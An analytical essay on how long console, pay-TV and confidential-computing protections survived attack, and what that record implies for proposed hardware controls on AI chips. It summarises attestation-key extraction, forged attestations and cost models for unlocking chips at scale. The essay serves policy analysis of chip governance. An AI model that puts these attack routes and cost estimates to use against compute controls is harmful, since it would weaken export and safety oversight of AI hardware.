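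In September 2026, Krohn announced in *FACEB13D exploit* (2026) that a group had unlocked the CMP 170HX's full 200 trillion operations per second and all 64 gigabytes of its usable memory. The A100 is one of the chips that US export rules have kept from China since 2022 (Rohlf, 2024). The limits on the CMP 170HX therefore lasted about five years, at least in public. By then the card was old enough for Krohn to call it "e-waste" in the title, so the unlock came too late to affect Nvidia's sales much.

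Around 2010 Intel sold a PC processor with some of its cache memory and other features locked until the customer paid for an activation code. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* says that the reaction was hostile and that Intel soon dropped the idea.

Intel tried again with On Demand, for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. According to Intel, customers could buy a permanent licence for a feature or pay for metered use. The features included special circuits for jobs such as moving data. On Demand therefore resembled two of the controls proposed for AI chips, operating licences and usage meters.

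Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025 and appears to have abandoned it. The likely reason was a lack of customers. TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* reports that large cloud companies saw little sense in paying extra for parts of a chip they had already bought. It is unclear whether anyone broke the locks. Even if nobody did, that would be weak evidence of their strength, because few people wanted the features enough to pay for them.

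### Confidential computing

A cloud company can normally read its customers' data, because its hypervisor controls the virtual machines they rent. To keep the company out, confidential computing uses the processor to encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key the company cannot read, and to prevent the hypervisor from altering that memory.

Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. Intel's SGX, which software that plays Ultra HD Blu-rays on PCs relied on, protects part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

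Attestation gives the customer evidence that the protection is on. The processor signs a hash of the virtual machine's software with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer sends the decryption key for the data only if the hash matches that of the approved software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

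Nvidia offers confidential computing on its data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the world's AI work. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as the generations that support it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works. Each GPU has secure boot and a fused key that proves its identity. The GPU and the customer's virtual machine agree on a session key to encrypt the data they exchange. The encryption changes with every message, so the receiver can detect altered or repeated ones. The customer's programs start only after attestation succeeds.

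Nvidia also disables debugging access in this mode, evidently having learned from the kind of mistake that exposed several consoles. But Hopper GPUs don't encrypt the data they pass directly to each other, a gap Nvidia closed in Blackwell. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the system, found that bulk data is protected but some of the information used to manage it is unencrypted.

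The GPU also depends on the server's main processor, which must support TDX or SEV-SNP. If an attacker breaks the protection on that processor, the GPU's own defences may not be enough.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, academics published three attacks on these processors that used cheap hardware attached to a server's memory:

| Attack | Universities | Products | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
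| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack on AMD processors that needed only $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but these did not stop Battering RAM. KU Leuven and SecurityWeek describe Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap.

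In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this research to servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. They note that earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

Researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a false report for any machine, including one with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running GPU programs without protection, by presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. So they could undermine a check on a GPU by attacking the processor beside it.

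A key stolen from one server can do damage beyond that server. Each Intel server has its own key, but a customer who accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor will also accept any number of forged reports signed with the stolen key. The per-unit cost *c* is then close to zero until somebody notices and revokes the key. A customer who keeps a record of every machine might notice that the same key has signed reports for several of them.

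Some systems made the damage worse by giving many machines the same key, as pay-TV companies had done. The blockchain network Secret, which had a market value of $57 million, gave the same master key to all the servers that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking one server.

### Why the manufacturers did not fix them

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. Intel (2025) said it would not list the first two attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and that it had explained in 2021 that its memory encryption gave only limited protection against someone with physical access. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel took the same position on the third attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it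 planned no mitigations.

AMD has sometimes released updates against attacks that it considers outside its threat model. It did so for another physical attack in December 2025, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to fix because it is in the processor's encryption circuits. Intel has indicated that no update to existing processors can change those circuits. Its earlier SGX chips for PCs had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of the safeguards to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Intel says an optional integrity check on newer Xeons adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

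For ordinary cloud computing, the manufacturers' position is reasonable. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the customer trusts the cloud company to protect the hardware but distrusts it as the operator of the hypervisor. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. The attacks show what happens when the person holding the hardware can't be trusted. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a server at home if it passes attestation, and its owner may be able to profit by cheating.

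The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks matters even more when a control is aimed at the chip's owner, because those are then the attacks to expect. Nvidia's plans raise the same problem, because the company says it now encourages AI companies to run their secret models on customers' own servers. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the operator of such a server should not be able to see the model, but lists physical attack among the threats the system does not protect against. Nertney and Mandakolathur had claimed a little more in 2025, when they listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and excluded only sophisticated ones.

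### New attacks and remedies in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another cheap device that works against both TDX and SEV-SNP and can forge TDX attestations. An attacker can install it in minutes. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the server's memory, which made it easier to notice.

Other attacks needed no physical access. One called Fabricked gives a malicious cloud company full access to virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and lets it forge their attestations. It succeeds every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack with similar results, and *SKYFALL* describes another that leaks data from protected virtual machines.

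*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) attacks AMD's way of recovering from a break. Attestation keys on SEV-SNP chips depend on the firmware version, so a key stolen from old firmware becomes useless after an update. On the first generation of these chips, the attack uses outdated firmware to extract the secret seed from which the chip derives its keys, which lets a server with a known flaw pass as an updated one.

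AMD cannot dismiss these software attacks as out of scope, because SEV-SNP is designed to protect virtual machines from a malicious hypervisor. Software attacks are also easier to repeat across thousands of servers than physical attacks, because the owner does not have to open each machine.

Attestation can also fail without a stolen key. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research showing that an attacker can redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the customer has checked a genuine one. The protocol checks what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. The affected products included a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

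Several blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by also checking where servers are. Some accept only servers in known cloud data centres, and a stricter version accepts only listed processors known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, and that a real fix requires new encryption hardware. These checks help a customer who trusts the company running the data centre. If that company is suspected of cheating, someone independent has to confirm where the chips are and watch who opens the servers.

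## How long did protections last, and what did breaking them cost?

Nintendo's Switch 2 went on sale on 5 June 2025 (scudo005, *Switch 2 things that happened*). One day later somebody got it to run custom code, though the finder said this had no practical purpose (Tom's Hardware, *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*). On 18 October 2026, Hajhamid published an exploit that takes over some of the console's system services and can modify games (*jailbreaking the switch 2*, 2026). The exploit has to be repeated after every restart, and nobody has publicly broken the code that starts the console. Depending on what counts as a break, the Switch 2's protections lasted one day, lasted 16 months or are still unbroken.

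For other systems too, how long the protection lasted depends on what counts as a break. Hackers claimed to have the PlayStation 5's root keys in November 2021 (The Verge's *A pair of PS5 hacks could be the first steps towards jailbreaking* (2021)), but the first jailbreak came in October 2022 (The Verge (2022)). HDCP lasted about a year if the 2001 paper counts as a break, and ten years if only the leaked master key does.

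The table below counts a console as broken when somebody publicly shows unapproved software running with enough control to change games or the system that runs them. This leaves out hacked disc drives that only play copied games, and the 2024 Xbox exploit that controlled only apps. For smart cards and discs, a break is a public method of opening locked content. For graphics cards, it is a public way to regain most of the locked performance. The table omits HDCP because its break has two possible dates, and printers because the time to a break starts over with each firmware update.

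| System | Launch | First public break | Months | First cheap method | Did new hardware restore security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSkyB 09 card | May 1994 | July 1994 | 2 | October 1994 | Partly |
| DVD (CSS) | 1996 | October 1999 | about 36 | October 1999 | No |
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | 6 | 2002 | No |
| DirecTV fourth card | April 2002 | None known by end of 2010 | 104+ | None known | Not needed |
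| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | December 2006 | 13 | Late 2009 | Yes, until 2025 |
| HD DVD (AACS) | 2006 | December 2006 | about 9 | May 2007 | No |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | 45 | August 2010 | Not the 2009 model |
| Wii | November 2006 | December 2007 | 13 | 2008 | No |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | December 2015 | 25 | By 2019 | Sony relied on updates |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 148 | None yet | Yes, so far |
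| Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 | 2018 | Yes, until 2020 |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | 23 | October 2022, old firmware only | Sony relied on updates |
| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | None by December 2026 | 73+ | None | Not needed |
| GeForce RTX 3060 mining limiter | February 2021 | March 2021 | 1 | March 2021 | Partly, until May 2022 |
| Nvidia CMP 170HX | 2021 | September 2026 | about 60 | Unclear | No revision known |
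| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | 16 | October 2026 | Nintendo relied on an update |

New hardware delayed attackers in five of these cases, but it protected only units that had not yet been sold. The exception was BSkyB, which mailed replacement cards to its customers.

### Estimating survival

Two systems in the table have no known break, so their full lifetimes are unknown, or "censored" in statistical terms. The Xbox Series X and S, for example, have lasted at least 73 months. Leaving out these two systems, or treating them as if they had broken in December 2026, would make protections look weaker than they are.

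The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, counts each system for as long as anyone has observed it. It estimates the share of systems that survive beyond time *t*:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − breaks / at risk)

The product has one factor for each time, up to *t*, at which a break occurred. "At risk" is the number of systems still unbroken and under observation just before that time.

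All 16 systems are at risk in month 1, when one breaks, so the first factor is 15/16. By month 9, four have broken and *S* is 12/16, or 75%. Three of the remaining 12 break in month 13, which multiplies *S* by 1 − 3/12, lowering it to 56%. *S* reaches 50% at month 16, the median lifetime. It is 44% at two years and 19% at five.

Censoring makes no difference to the estimate in the first five years, because both unbroken systems lasted longer than that. But if the table had left out those two systems, only one of 14 would have survived five years, or 7% instead of 19%. After month 104 only the Xbox One is left, so its break in month 148 takes the estimate from 19% to zero. Because that drop comes from one console, it is not evidence that every protection fails within 13 years.

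Even if these 16 systems were a random sample of all protections, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 70% for two-year survival and from 4% to 46% for five-year survival. The data can rule out the idea that nearly all such protections last for many years, but not much else.

### Which breaks are missing?

The sample is also biased toward famous breaks, which makes lifetimes look too short. Locks that nobody cared about rarely get into the record, and few people would have heard of the CMP 170HX's limits if nobody had removed them.

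Secret breaks have the opposite effect. In September 2026 a hacker called Jordy reported two PlayStation 5 flaws for a reward and learned that someone else had already reported them, according to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026). The following month another developer demonstrated what looked like a break of newer PlayStation 5 firmware and kept it private (TechSpot, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering*, 2026). BSkyB's later cards were also broken in private.

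A third problem is that these times are counted from launch, but they should be counted from when somebody starts trying to break the protection. The GameCube's protection was weak but lasted 12 months. According to *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), a blog post on why hackers attack consoles, much of the hacker community ignored the GameCube until they had finished with the more powerful Xbox. Hajhamid's jailbreak of the Switch 2 took about two weeks of substantial effort, although the console had been on sale for 16 months. The Xbox One was broken about twelve years after launch, but about two years after Markus Gaasedelen started on it.

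But counting only from when the successful attacker started leaves out the time spent by everyone who failed earlier. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026) reports that Gaasedelen himself said researchers had tried and failed for years to break the Xbox One. A fair measure would add up all the time skilled people spent on each system, but nobody has recorded that.

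### Do consoles fall when hobbyists are locked out?

In December 2010 bushing and colleagues, of the hacker group fail0verflow, argued that the PlayStation 3 had lasted so long because its owners could run Linux on it. They showed a table of 13 devices, with how long each had lasted before it was hacked and the hackers' motive. The iPhone had lasted 11 days and the iPad one day. They marked the PlayStation 3 "hacked after it was closed" and changed its lifetime from four years to 12 months.

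An earlier version of the table appeared in a 2007 conference talk, and *Playstation 3 Hacking* explains the reasoning behind it. For almost every device listed, the hackers wanted to run Linux or their own programs, and piracy followed as a side effect. Sony removed that motive by letting owners install Linux from the start. In September 2009 it launched a slimmer model without Linux support, and in April 2010 an update removed the feature from older models. George Hotz got into the hypervisor in January 2010, and a company announced the PSJailbreak device that August, 11 months after the slim model came out. *Playstation 3 Hacking* suggests that the console might never have been hacked if Sony had kept Linux.

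Readers of the post strongly disagreed. Several said piracy had been the real motive, and that teams selling modchips for $150 did not expect to profit from hobbyists. One commenter, who claimed to have written such a hack, admitted adding anti-piracy features only as legal cover. Others pointed out that the table omitted the hacked Xbox 360 disc drives of 2006, which were useful only for playing copied games. PSJailbreak was also a commercial product that allowed piracy, and its makers may have started work before Sony removed Linux from the older models.

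The ten consoles in the table of lifetimes allow a rough test of whether consoles last longer when ordinary owners have an official way to run their own software. Seven had no such way before the month of the first break, and they lasted between 6 and 25 months, with a median of 13. The Xbox 360 is one of the seven because Microsoft first let paying members run home-made games on it in December 2006, the month it was broken. The other three, the PlayStation 3, the Xbox One and the Xbox Series X and S, did have an official way, and they have lasted 45, 148 and at least 73 months. If openness made no difference, the chance that the three open consoles would outlast all seven closed ones would be 1 in 120.

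This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two of the three are Microsoft consoles with similar security designs and so are not independent cases. The Xbox One also went unbroken for more than two years before Microsoft opened developer mode to ordinary owners, about as long as the PlayStation 4 went unbroken in total. The PlayStation 3 is the only console whose maker took hobbyists' access away, so only it tests the claim that a console is broken soon after hobbyists lose access.

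Hackers also attack consoles for other reasons. In *Console Hacking 2015*, fail0verflow says it took up the PlayStation 4 because hacking consoles is fun and this one was "hard enough to be interesting, and easy enough to be practical". Giving hobbyists access probably does remove some skilled attackers. But it would not have protected pay-TV cards, films or mining limits, because their attackers wanted the locked product itself.

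### What does an attack cost?

Defeating *N* devices costs a total of *F* + *m* · *N*, where *F* is the research cost and *m* is the per-unit cost, written *c* in earlier sections. The four examples below use very rough figures:

| Attack | *F* | *m* | Cost per unit, *N* = 100 | Cost per unit, *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Xbox, with a modchip | $7,500 | $150 | $225 | $151 |
| Switch 2 jailbreak | $5,000 | $25 | $75 | $26 |
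| Serious PlayStation software flaw | $50,000 | close to $0 | $500 | $5 |
| Infineon security chip, opened in a laboratory | $200,000 | $2,300 | $4,300 | $2,320 |

For the two consoles, *F* is based on an assumed $2,500 for a week of a hacker's time. Huang needed three weeks to extract the first Xbox's key, and a commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* put the cost of the equipment at under $200. The Switch 2's *m* is the $25 price of a game that the jailbreak requires, according to GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbroken for the first time thanks to AI*. The PlayStation figure is the $50,000 that Sony pays for reports of the most critical flaws, according to De Meo's *A PlayStation Console Critical Vulnerability Was Recently Fixed*. Finding such a flaw may cost much more or less.

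Split among 10,000 users, the cost of the research adds less than a dollar per unit to either console attack. If a design forces each owner to pay for laboratory time, breaking it stays expensive per unit at any scale.

Competition also lowers *m*. After PSJailbreak went on sale, hobbyists worked out how it operated and made the attack run on several other devices, so PlayStation 3 owners no longer needed to buy the original. Makers can raise *m* again by changing the hardware, as Nintendo did with the revised Switch, which owners could not modify without soldering. The parts for this could be very cheap, so for many owners the main difficulty was finding someone able to fit them.

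*N* is usually much smaller than the number of devices sold. By late 2010 Nintendo had sold 73 million Wiis, while the Homebrew Channel, the main program for running hobbyists' software, had a million users. That is about 1.4% of the consoles sold, not counting people who used only pirated discs.

### Have protections lasted longer since 2013?

The median lifetime was 13 months for the eight systems in the table that launched before 2013 and 23 months for the eight that launched in 2013 or later. With so few systems, chance could easily explain the difference.

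Microsoft accounts for most of the improvement in how long console protections lasted. Protections on the Switch, Switch 2, PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5 lasted 13 to 25 months, somewhat longer than those on the first Xbox, the Xbox 360 and the Wii, but not as long as those on the PlayStation 3.

The date of the first break understates the improvement, however, because early breaks now work for fewer people. The PlayStation 5 jailbreak of October 2022 worked only on firmware already a year old. The first exploit to work on nearly every version, called Relapse, came in September 2026, almost six years after the console's launch (TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026)). Owners who kept their consoles updated generally could not use the earlier attacks.

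Console makers have also made jailbreaking less attractive. Prado notes that anyone who jailbreaks a PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's online network, which many players value more than running unapproved software. This deterrent protects sales but doesn't make the console harder to attack.

### Is AI shortening the time to a break?

The Switch 2 provides the most direct evidence. Hajhamid gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, physical control of a Switch and a Switch 2. It could press the controls, watch the screen and restart a crashed console with a small motorised button-pusher. Codex failed at its first goal, which was only to run code inside an ordinary program.

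Hajhamid then switched to a programming app made for the first Switch. He reasoned that older software would lack some of the new console's defences, and the first Switch's broken root of trust made its software readable. Codex found a usable flaw in the app. The first Switch's weakness thus helped to expose its successor, but a person had to see the opportunity.

The jailbreak was useful only briefly on updated consoles. TechSpot reports that the app soon disappeared from Nintendo's shop in the United States and Europe. By 10 November, Nintendo had apparently fixed the flaw (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*).

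The PlayStation 5 also suggests that hackers are finding new exploits faster. Hawking (2026) writes in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* that they used to spend months looking for one after each fix. But Relapse works on firmware that Sony had released only in July, and after Sony closed that hole, hackers privately broke the new version within weeks. Hawking suspects that AI coding assistants helped, but nobody has confirmed it.

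Outside consoles, the evidence that AI speeds up research is stronger:

- Apple spent five years building a memory protection into its newest chips. A small team using Anthropic's Claude Mythos got past it on a Mac in under a week, according to Witts (2026), in *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature*.
- Claude turned a published flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, into a working attack in about four hours of working time (Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026)).
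- Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model can find unknown flaws, analyse programs without their source code and build attacks from flaws that many users have not yet patched.

The last ability matters especially when owners want to attack their own devices. When a maker releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, then exploit it on any device whose owner has refused the update.

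There is much less evidence about physical attacks. AI-written simulators helped Gaasedelen, but his search of the Xbox One's timings still took between about 100,000 and several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering. AI can plan such a search and run it unattended, but each attempt still lasts as long as the console takes to start.

The table of lifetimes gives a rough idea of whether breaks have become more frequent. Before 2026, its systems spent a combined 46 years unbroken and had 11 breaks, about one for every four years of unbroken time. The four systems still unbroken and under observation when 2026 began spent a combined 2.6 years unbroken in 2026 and had three breaks, more than one per year. But the CMP 170HX is in the table largely because it broke, and AI's part in that break is unknown. Without it, there are only two breaks in 2026, too few to establish a trend.

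AI is therefore probably shortening the life of protections that depend on large, complicated software, because it lowers *F* and a software attack costs almost nothing per device. AI has helped less with physical attacks so far. It can shorten the months of research they require, but somebody still has to open each device and solder in a chip.

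## How far does the record apply to AI chips?

Chipmakers have not yet built most of the controls that researchers propose for AI chips, so attackers have had little to break. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 mechanisms are to practical use. Governments already restrict exports of AI chips, and inspectors could visit data centres today. Software that checks a chip's location needs only engineering, while usage meters and off-switches that can withstand tampering by their owners still need research. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make such hardware secure enough.

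### The proposals

An operating licence lets a chip run only while somebody keeps renewing its permission. For each renewal, the chip produces a new random number, and its owner sends that number to a licensing authority. The authority signs a reply that contains the number and permits a set amount of use. The owner can't reuse an old licence because it contains an old number. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing. The chip needs no internet connection, since the messages can travel on a memory stick. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal speed.

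The fastest way for chipmakers to introduce licences would be through firmware, using the secure boot and built-in keys that chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have. CNAS suggested adding early versions to exported chips with an update. James Petrie, who designed such a firmware scheme, accepts in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point could defeat it. The Xbox 360's reset glitch was an attack of this type and needed only a cheap modchip.

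A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each extra millisecond of delay can add as much as 150 kilometres of uncertainty, but using several servers in different places can narrow the area down. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years.

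An owner can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari therefore considers the check harder to spoof than GPS. But the check establishes only where the key is. Someone who extracted the key could leave a small device containing it in an approved country and move the chip elsewhere. The 2025 attacks on server attestation showed that researchers can extract such keys with cheap equipment.

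A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest option against a determined owner because firmware can access them. A meter does not have to identify what a calculation is for, which was the basic difficulty with Nvidia's mining limiter. However, somebody still has to add up the readings correctly, because a developer could present one large training run as many small jobs. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites, could be presented as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

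A flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor checks every instruction and all the data entering or leaving the AI chip. It could enforce licences, count operations and sign statements about how a company trained a model. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

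The closest precedent for flexHEG is the IBM 4758, a bank security module whose hardware Anderson's team never successfully attacked. An AI chip gives off far more heat than a bank module, which makes it harder to seal, and nobody has published a figure for how much the constant checking would slow the chip. The designers of flexHEG say that early versions may have to compromise on security. The guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and the 4758 leaked keys through its commands even though its hardware resisted attack.

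Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches* scatters thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip, so it has no single point of failure of this kind. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own licence exchange and usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's results become useless.

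A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Each block stores only a public key, so an attacker who reads it learns nothing useful. Disabling only some of the blocks also gains the attacker nothing. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of disabling each of 10,000 blocks without damaging the chip, they would disable all of them on only about one chip in 22,000.

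That calculation assumes that each block fails independently. If all the blocks share a design mistake, one method may defeat them all, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on the same chip. An attacker might also find a way to run programs using only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could issue unlimited licences, just as hackers could sign PlayStation 3 software after Sony exposed its key. Petrie recommends splitting the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

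### The US Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have concentrated on finding smuggled chips rather than switching them off. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

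The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's approved address, so the Act would not necessarily put any new control on a chip. It also limits the requirement to techniques feasible on the day it becomes law, which seems to rule out designs such as Petrie's at first.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

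The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. It was one of three chip bills that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that Congress was expected to release the text within days. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

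### Why AI chips are harder to protect than consoles

Hobbyists and small businesses broke most of the consoles. A government that wanted to unlock AI chips could use much better laboratories, including those that already reverse-engineer chips for national security. It could also avoid attacking the chip itself. The security engineer Chris Rohlf expects governments to go after the firmware's source code and the computers of the engineers who write it. Stealing this information might not be very difficult for a professional spy, since DirecTV lost the secrets of its fourth card to a student at a copying service.

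Hackers usually want credit or customers, but a government that broke a chip's controls would have no reason to announce it. BSkyB's later smart cards, which specialists broke in private, may be the better comparison.

An attack on AI chips does not have to be convenient either. The Xbox One glitch can take half an hour to work, which would annoy someone who wants to play a game. A data centre may leave its chips running for weeks, so half an hour at each start would hardly matter. It can also employ technicians to do the soldering, whereas modchip sellers needed a product that customers could fit themselves.

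Attackers also have much more to gain from breaking the controls on an AI chip. Microsoft wanted an attack on an Xbox One to cost more than about $600. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, which is at least 50 times as much. A government that considers AI important to its military may value the chip at far more than its price. Giving owners an official alternative to breaking the controls may have protected the Xbox One, but it would not protect an AI chip, because the attacker wants the computing power that the control restricts.

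### Why AI chips may be easier to protect

A console hack is useful even on a single console. Training a leading AI model typically takes more than 100,000 H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, so an attacker who can unlock a few hundred chips is not much closer to training one.

Computing power also cannot be copied. Once a pirate has used one broken player to decrypt a film, millions of people can watch it, but someone who unlocks one AI chip gains only the use of that chip. This protection ends when training is finished, because the owner can then copy the model freely.

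Large fleets of AI chips are also hard to hide because they sit in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. An inspector could count and examine the chips there, whereas Microsoft could never have inspected the consoles in millions of homes.

One company can also control much more of an AI chip's design. Nvidia designs its chips and writes their firmware and drivers. DVD protection and HDCP failed partly because, in each case, dozens of manufacturers had to follow the same weak standard. Nvidia can also afford better protection than a company that sells its hardware at a loss. An extra $350 of protection would add only 1% to the price of a $35,000 chip.

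Updates should also work better on AI chips, if the chips need a licence. Many PlayStation and printer owners kept getting around the manufacturer's controls by refusing updates. A licensing authority could refuse to renew the licence of any chip with outdated firmware, and CNAS proposes a security module that would force owners to update. Rohlf doubts that this will be straightforward when an adversary has the hardware. The record supports both views. Threatening to withhold a licence works while a chip still needs one, but not after someone has unlocked the chip to run without it.

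AI chips also become outdated quickly, which helps the defender. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips is doubling every ten months. If that continued for four years, the chips in use at the start would provide only about 4% of the total at the end. A control that lasted four years could therefore protect a chip for most of the time that the chip matters. The same growth would soon make today's unprotected chips a small share of the total, though they would still work.

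Some of these advantages could disappear. Ansari cites research showing that companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one case the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but if these methods work for larger models, an attacker could spread unlocked chips among many small sites, where inspectors would have much more trouble finding them.

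### What would an attack cost?

Suppose, for illustration, that the research for an attack costs $50 million (*F*) and unlocking each chip then costs $2,000 (*m*). The research budget is 250 times what Tarnovsky estimated for Infineon's security chip, while the cost per chip is about the same as his figure. The total comes to $5,000 + $2,000 = $7,000 per chip if the attacker unlocks 10,000 chips, and $500,000 + $2,000 = $502,000 per chip if the attacker unlocks 100.

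At a price of $35,000 per chip, the large attack adds a fifth to the cost of each chip, while the small one costs more than 14 times as much as the chip itself. The attacker breaks even at about 1,500 chips, when unlocking a chip costs as much as buying it. For a fleet of 100,000 chips priced at $3.5 billion, the whole attack would cost $250 million, or about 7% extra. Needing many chips makes an attacker easier to find, but it also makes the research cheap relative to the value of the chips.

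The table compares this attack with two others that have the same research budget:

| Attack | *F* | *m* | Cost per chip, 100 chips | Cost per chip, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on each chip | $50 million | $2,000 | $502,000 | $7,000 |
| 10,000 precise edits on each chip | $50 million | $83,000 | $583,000 | $88,000 |
| Class break, for the group that finds it | $50 million | close to $0 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
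| The same class break, once public | $0 | close to $0 | close to $0 | close to $0 |

The second row is a rough estimate for Petrie's security blocks. It assumes that each edit takes a minute on an ion-beam machine and that the machine and its operator cost $500 an hour, the middle of Keysight's range for the RP2350. Unlocking 10,000 chips would then cost about $880 million, more than twice the price of the chips. Petrie wanted the design to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. On these assumptions, the cost alone would be slightly too low to stop it. But the work would take 190 years on a single machine, so the project would need dozens of these scarce machines. It might also ruin many chips.

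A class break is somewhat cheaper than laboratory work for the group that discovers it, at $5,000 a chip instead of $7,000, but the bigger difference is speed. If laboratory work took six hours per chip, as in Tarnovsky's attack, ten workstations running day and night would need about eight months to unlock 10,000 chips. The group could unlock them all in an afternoon by exploiting a firmware flaw.

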